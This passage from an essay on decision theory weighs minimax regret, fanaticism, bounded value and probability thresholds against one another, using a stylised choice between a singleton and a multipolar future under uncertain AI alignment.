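The most famous objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose again that the multipolar world guarantees 30 units, so only two states matter. A third option now becomes available that produces nothing if alignment works and 90 units if it fails.

| | Alignment works | Alignment fails | Greatest regret without the third option | Greatest regret with it |
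|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 100 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Multipolar world | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Third option | 0 | 90 | – | 100 |

With two options, minimax regret selects the singleton. Adding a third option raises the best result available when alignment fails from 30 units to 90. This triples the singleton's greatest regret, so the rule selects the multipolar world instead. The rule does not select the third option, because its greatest regret is the largest of the three.

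This looks even stranger when we compare the options in pairs. The singleton beats the multipolar world because its greatest regret is 30 units, while the multipolar world's is 70. The third option also beats the multipolar world, with a greatest regret of 30 units against 60. So the multipolar world loses to each of the other options in a pair but wins when all three are available.

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest, a requirement known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies it, because adding an option doesn't change the worst outcome of any other. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that maxmin expected utility satisfies it too. Minimising regret can violate it even when the chooser has a range of probabilities. In that paper's example, a player who minimises regret is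 indifferent among three of her four actions, but if one of the three becomes unavailable, she is no longer indifferent between the other two.

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker requirement, which is that a new option can't change the choice among the existing ones if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good. Adding such an option leaves the best available result in each state the same, so the regrets of the existing options don't change. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this requirement in a version of minimax regret designed to keep a person's plans consistent as data arrive. The requirement doesn't rule out the example above, because the third option is the best one when alignment fails.

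Anderson and Zachary worry that people could exploit the rule. A company that wants a planner to choose its project can propose a second one just to make a competitor's look worse. Similarly, opponents of a singleton could propose a plan they didn't expect anyone to adopt. A plan that would yield more than 70 units if alignment fails and less than 30 if alignment works would be enough.

### Manski's defence

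Manski, the economist who has done most to promote minimax regret for public policy, thinks violating Chernoff's requirement is no reason to reject the rule. He observes that Chernoff supported the requirement only with his own feeling about what a reasonable rule would do. Manski cares whether the violation leads to bad results. When minimax regret selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The economist Amartya Sen had also argued that such requirements can't be judged apart from the context of the decision.

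*Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) adds that a decision maker only has to choose from the options she actually has. A farmer deciding what to plant wants a good profit from the crops available this year. It doesn't matter to her in practice whether her choice would be consistent with the one she would make from a different list of crops.

There is also a more positive reason for the menu to matter. Before the third option appeared, a failed singleton left the world at most 30 units below what it could have had, but afterwards the shortfall was 90. Someone who wants never to fall far short of what was possible should care about that increase. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) describes this aim as being near the best achievable result in every state and considers it desirable.

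This defence works better for the farmer than for governments choosing between world orders. The farmer knows which crops she can plant, but governments argue about which political arrangements are possible, and they may have an interest in overstating the feasibility of some and dismissing others. The set of options can also change while they are deciding. If the third option proved unworkable halfway through negotiations, a government that followed minimax regret would switch its support from the multipolar world to the singleton, without having learned anything new about either.

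Manski finds that a decision maker following minimax regret should divide things between two options when possible. A health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better should give each to some of the patients, so that a mistake never affects everyone. If the multipolar world guarantees 30 units, the corresponding division would be 70% singleton and 30% multipolar world, which has a regret of 21 whether alignment works or fails. But a singleton that controlled only 70% of the resources would not be a singleton. The world could instead hold a lottery with those odds. Everyone would then end up under the same arrangement, and 21 would be only the average regret calculated before the draw.

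Manski does not claim that minimax regret is the only rational rule. He thinks everyone should accept only one requirement under complete uncertainty, which is to avoid an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. If people know the probabilities and choose to use them, he thinks they should also avoid options that are worse by first-order stochastic dominance. In the standard example, neither requirement rules out the singleton or the multipolar world, so on his view a person could rationally choose either.

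## Small chances of enormous value

Maximin lets an unlikely disaster determine a choice. Maximising expected value on a linear valuation has the opposite fault, because a large enough triumph can determine the choice even if it is unlikely. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is so large that a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain.

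Caring about small chances is not fanatical in itself. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, describes a woman who skips her mother's birthday party because her cough, probably an allergy, might give her grandfather COVID-19. Choosing the singleton doesn't require fanaticism either, since its chance of success is 40%. But the argument for choosing it multiplies each payoff by its probability, so a large enough payoff can outweigh any probability, however small. In the standard example, the multipolar world has the higher average if the singleton's chance of success is below 27%, but only because a singleton cannot win more than 100 units.

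Under a linear valuation, the smaller the safe alternative, the longer the odds worth accepting. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so any chance above 1 in 20 billion of filling them all would be worth more than the certainty of filling the Milky Way equally well. A common-sense utopia occupies one star system out of 10²², so the 0.001% chance of a near-best future mentioned earlier is about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

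Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that someone could accept this ranking but refuse the gamble. She would avoid acting like a fanatic, but she would still judge the gamble to be better, and they concede that this judgement seems wrong too.

### Double or nothing with the world

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put a repeated version of the problem to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX (transcript in Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*). Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it.

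| Rounds | Expected number of worlds | Chance that anything survives | Worlds if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 34 | 1.96 | 1 in 9 billion | 17 billion |
| 100 | 7.2 | 1 in 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Each round raises the expected number of worlds by 2%, so for a person with a linear valuation, stopping after any fixed number of rounds is worse than playing one more. But a person who never stops will lose everything with probability 1. Repetition made Buchak's series of a hundred coin flips safer because wins could offset losses, whereas here a single loss ends the game.

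Bankman-Fried never explicitly said he would keep playing, but he didn't object when Cowen assumed he would. He had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. When Cowen suggested that this would gamble the world into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". It might, but the chance of the world surviving ten rounds is about 1 in 840.

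He also asked how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but set that doubt aside. He assumed that the two Earths could not interact, because otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway, in which case a copy would not double the value.

The second qualification matters a great deal for real choices about the future because reachable resources are finite. Going from one galaxy to 20 billion takes only about 34 doublings. Going from 30 units to 100 takes fewer than two, so anyone choosing between a successful multipolar world and a singleton would soon run out of resources to double.

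Diminishing value can lead people to refuse Cowen's game, but ordinary caution of this kind is not enough to prevent fanaticism. A person who values x at xᵃ accepts the first round only if a is above about 0.97. But someone with a square-root valuation will still give up any sure good for a one-in-a-million chance of something more than a trillion times as large. So will someone who follows Buchak's rule with k = 2 and a linear valuation.

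### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every rule for ranking prospects has at least one of three unattractive features, so replacing expected value with another rule would still leave at least one of them.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" begins with a dying man. God gives him a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

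Someone who thinks he went wrong has to say where. The possible answers are:

- Timidity: at some point a slight drop in the probability of a prize outweighs any finite increase in its size.
- Recklessness: the man was right to take every trade. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Intransitivity: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

The proof follows the same steps as the story. If timidity is false, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability. A finite number of such steps can lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect in the series is better than the sure thing at its start, so recklessness is true. The argument does not require multiplying values by probabilities.

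Timidity requires rejecting some changes that are surely improvements, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid person might say that a 9.9% chance is never better, however many lives it would save. Now suppose the raffle is changed to save 10,000 lives if it pays out, except that one time in a hundred a fault reduces the number to 999. This is surely better, since a payout will almost certainly save 9,000 more lives and at worst will save one fewer. Suppose the raffle is changed in this way a thousand times, with each change making the prize ten times larger and saving one fewer life if the fault occurs. It then has a 9.9% chance of saving a number of lives with more than a thousand digits, and it saves no one if the fault occurs. The timid person doesn't consider this better than the original raffle, so they have to reject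 at least one of the changes along the way.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, although most philosophers treat it as a reason to reject whatever implies it. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from dying of malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. He agrees that choosing the research seems absurd, but he doesn't trust that intuition, because people misjudge even much larger probabilities. In experiments, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, as if it were zero.

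He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, without limit. His opening argument is a series of trades like the devil's, and he accepts that a determined opponent could simply refuse one of them. The next argument relies on scale independence, the principle that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that a chance ε of any prize at all is never better than some sure value v. There are two possibilities:

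1. For some smaller sure value, a chance ε of a large enough prize is better. Then multiply all the payoffs until the smaller value equals v. The sure thing now wins, so the ranking has changed and scale independence fails.
2. No sure value, however small, is worse than a chance ε of any prize. Then somewhere between ε and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

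The bounded valuation x/(x + 30), for example, violates scale independence. It favours the multipolar world in the standard example. If all the payoffs were a hundred times smaller, so that a singleton offered 1 unit and a multipolar world 0.3, it would favour the singleton, even though the odds and the ratio between the payoffs would be the same. This seems reasonable if the numbers measure resources. But Wilkinson means them to measure value itself, and he thinks it makes no sense for a unit of value to be worth less because there are already many others.

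His last two arguments involve events that nobody can affect. Suppose a person who rejects fanaticism prefers a safe option to a risky one, and is also uncertain how much good and bad there was in ancient Egypt. That amount is part of the world's total value whatever she does. If her uncertainty about it is wide enough and has the right shape, then whatever total we pick, the risky option gives a better chance of reaching it, so the risky option is better by stochastic dominance. Her choice therefore depends on her beliefs about ancient Egypt, which seem irrelevant to it.

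Now suppose her uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and years of archaeology could remove it. She already knows that she will prefer the safe option whatever the archaeologists find. But she has to prefer the risky one until they report. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Trouble on the other side

Russell is not persuaded by this argument or a similar one from Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them create trouble for fanatics too. Beckstead and Thomas's argument relies on separability, which here means that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. In Russell's counterexample, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The number w is 2 if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The table shows how many happy lives each lottery creates, and one extra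 coin decides which column applies.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery W | w | w |
| Lottery X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Lottery Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X here and Y far away | 2w | 2w |
| W here and W far away | 2w | 2w |

W gives 2, 4, 8, ... lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. X and Y each give 1, 3, 7, ... lives with the same probabilities, so W is better than either by stochastic dominance. By separability, having W in both places is then better than having X in one and Y in the other. But the last two rows are identical, so if only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true.

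Wilkinson's archaeology argument rests on the rule that people should already make the judgement they know they would make after learning more. Fanatics also break this rule. The average payoff of W is infinite, because each of its infinitely many possible results adds 1 to the average, so a fanatic would swap any actual winnings for a fresh ticket. If she compares two separate tickets, she knows that she will prefer the second once she learns what the first pays, whatever the amount, and the same is true in reverse. The rule would therefore require her to judge each ticket better than the other, which is inconsistent.

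Russell adds that narrower versions of both principles, together with stronger assumptions elsewhere, again support fanaticism, though he does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Beckstead and Thomas also show that the difficulty about tickets affects every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected values. Such a theory must either allow a gamble to be better than every one of its possible results, or deny that an option that turns out at least as well as another in every case is at least as good.

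Paul Christiano's forum post *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* discusses the same family of conflicts. One reader replied that the problem is combining unlimited utilities with probabilities that fall too slowly. If the probability of winning 2ⁿ lives were 3/4ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, the average would be just 3 lives. This is a good answer to the paradoxes about infinite averages, but it doesn't address fanaticism, which requires only one finite prize and a small chance of winning it.

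### How large a prize would a singleton need?

In the standard example, the choice depends in practice on whether a large enough prize exists. The table shows how many units a successful singleton must produce to be better than the multipolar world, at three chances of success.

| Valuation | 40% chance | 1% chance | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.5 | 2,700 | 27 billion |
| Square root | 152 | 243,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
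| Bounded: x/(x + 30) | No prize is enough | No prize is enough | No prize is enough |
| Linear, ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 | 67.5 | 2,700 | No prize is enough |

Everything reachable amounts to 100 units, so the two prizes of 67.5 are the only ones in the table that are possible. A person with a linear valuation can therefore accept a singleton at 40% and reject it at 1% without a rule against fanaticism. She faces fanatical choices only if the alternative is very poor, such as a civilisation confined to one galaxy, or if the universe offers far more than anyone now thinks.

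Fanaticism can also count against a singleton. Russell defines a negative form, in which any sure loss is better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater loss. The singleton's lead is 13 units, so a one-in-a-million chance that it brings a future worth −13 million units would cancel that lead. Finite resources again limit how bad a future can be. If a unit of resources used cruelly does ten times as much harm as a unit used well does good, the worst possible future is worth −1,000 units, and its chance would have to be 1.3% to cancel the lead.

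### Putting a ceiling on value

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles: that "better than" never runs in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. Turning this conflict into an argument for a weak version of fanaticism requires more contentious assumptions. Someone who accepts the three principles may still be able to reject fanaticism by keeping some of the intuitions and giving up others.

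The most familiar way to avoid recklessness is to put a ceiling on value. Beckstead and Thomas note that an expected value theory is reckless exactly when it sets no upper limit on value. On the valuation x/(x + 30), the multipolar world scores 0.45 and the ceiling is 1, so a singleton with less than a 45% chance of success cannot be better than the multipolar world, however valuable success would be.

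But a ceiling blocks long shots only when the safe option is already fairly close to it. On the same valuation, a sure Milky Way is still worse than a 1 in 4 billion chance of all the reachable galaxies. For the sure Milky Way to be better, the ceiling would have to be so low that one galaxy achieved a good part of all possible value. Then 30 units and 100 units, which are both billions of galaxies, would be almost equally good, and the multipolar world would beat the singleton in the standard example by about 0.9 to 0.4. A ceiling low enough to rule out absurd gambles therefore leaves little reason to take the singleton's 40% chance.

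Beckstead and Thomas mainly object that ceilings on value produce extreme caution in ordinary gambles. Suppose ten billion happy years bring someone very near the limit. One coin toss gives her that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She must choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more to her than all the additional happy years.

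A ceiling on value can also favor long shots. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost sure that earlier ages were wonderful too. If they are right, the world's total value is already close to the ceiling, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. There is much more room to add value if they are wrong. It may therefore be better to help a few people only in the unlikely case that the historians are wrong than to help everyone only in the likely case that they are right.

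If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, value is nearly linear over the range that humanity can affect, so small chances of large gains become attractive again. Applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes avoids this, but Greaves and colleagues showed that it can favour stochastically dominated options.

Uncertainty about the ceiling creates another problem. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, as does each theory of value she takes seriously. Suppose also that she prefers one option to another whenever all the theories rank it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem of Harsanyi's then implies that her utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If one theory's utility has no limit, neither does the sum, so even a one-in-a-million credence in such a theory makes her reckless. She could avoid this by following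 only the theory she finds most likely, but then she would ignore a theory she considered almost as likely.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Instead of limiting value, a person could treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. The usual case for maximising expected value is that results come close to their averages in the long run. One of Monton's arguments is that a person lives only once, and not for very long, so a policy that needs a trillion attempts to succeed is no use to her.

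Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life. He replies that in morality the good in the world depends on countless decisions by different people, and over enough of them even unlikely gambles will sometimes succeed. This reply is much weaker for the decision about who will rule the reachable universe, because humanity will make that decision only once. He could appeal to decisions by other civilisations, since he thinks the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but people on Earth would not benefit if those civilisations' gambles succeeded.

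The simplest form of the rule, which ignores every outcome with a probability below some threshold, fails because any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. "Ten more happy years" might have a probability of a half, but each exact way of spending those years has a probability below the threshold, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to evaluate. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1 in a billion chance that a singleton goes well would count for almost nothing, while a chance of 1% or 40% would count about as much as it does under ordinary expected value.

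Their repaired rule still has a sharp cutoff. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also doesn't prevent gambling on long odds, since a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize would still be better than any sure good. No threshold seems to exclude all the objectionable gambles without also excluding some acceptable ones.

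A worse problem for AI policy is that small risks add up. Suppose developers run a million experiments, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If they ignore that chance every time, they accept a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. They can avoid this by judging all the experiments together, but then the verdict depends on how many experiments they group together and whose experiments they include.

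### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Tarsney has also explored a much more permissive rule, under which a rational person must avoid stochastically dominated options but may otherwise choose as she likes. Neither future dominates in the standard example, so the rule at first seems to allow both.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes the rule more demanding. Suppose the total value of unaffected events elsewhere is independent of what happens on Earth and differs from its central estimate by an average of s units, with larger deviations exponentially rarer in both directions. If s is at least 77, the singleton is at least as likely as the multipolar world to reach any given level of total value. The 90% chance of 30 units matters less for reaching any particular level when events elsewhere often change the total by more than that. Under these assumptions, a rational person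 has to choose the singleton, even if she is very cautious about total value.

By the same calculation, for a singleton with a 1% chance of success to dominate, s would have to be about 2,700 units and the prize larger still. For a chance of one in a billion, s would have to be about 27 billion units. A given amount of uncertainty can therefore make a moderate gamble compulsory while leaving one with a tiny chance of success optional, which fits many people's judgements better than either fanaticism or a fixed threshold.

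The shape of the uncertainty matters as much as its size. If large deviations elsewhere followed a normal distribution, whose extremes are much rarer, the singleton would not dominate, however wide the distribution was. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has the right shape and is wide enough to settle many gambles with chances of one in a billion or better. If so, the rule would require many choices that look fanatical.

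The main problem with the rule is the one Wilkinson described with ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley. A cautious person who doesn't know how much value distant planets contain has to choose the singleton. If astronomers discovered the exact amount, she would be free to choose the multipolar world, whatever the amount was. It is hard to see why she should have to choose the singleton until then. The rule also gives no guidance when neither option dominates, as is the case with most minute chances.

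### If the prize could be infinite

Finite resources mostly rule out the fanatical gambles, but not if some undiscovered physics allows infinitely many happy lives. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good, on the modest assumptions that an infinite payoff is better than a finite one and that a dominance principle holds. They imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a utopia. Each failure makes these descendants more confident that they are wasting their time, but they keep looking because they never become certain.

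Someone obsessed with enormous value could still prefer a multipolar world. Only the chance of finding such a method would matter to them, and in the standard example a multipolar world is 2.25 times as likely as a singleton to succeed at all. A singleton would be better only if 100 units of resources gave more than 2.25 times the chance of finding the method that 30 units would. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect steeply diminishing returns to such a search, because a civilisation would try the most promising ideas first. If they are right, this person would choose the multipolar world, which is also the safer one.

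Some philosophers would stop calculating well before this point. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can rationally set it aside when it leads to paradox. His proposal is attractive for the devil's tickets, where something has clearly gone wrong. It is harder to apply to a singleton with a 40% chance of success, because the probabilities are ordinary and only the values are huge. Someone who gives up the theory whenever values are huge would have to choose between the two futures without it. The debate has also continued in *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's article and later Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).
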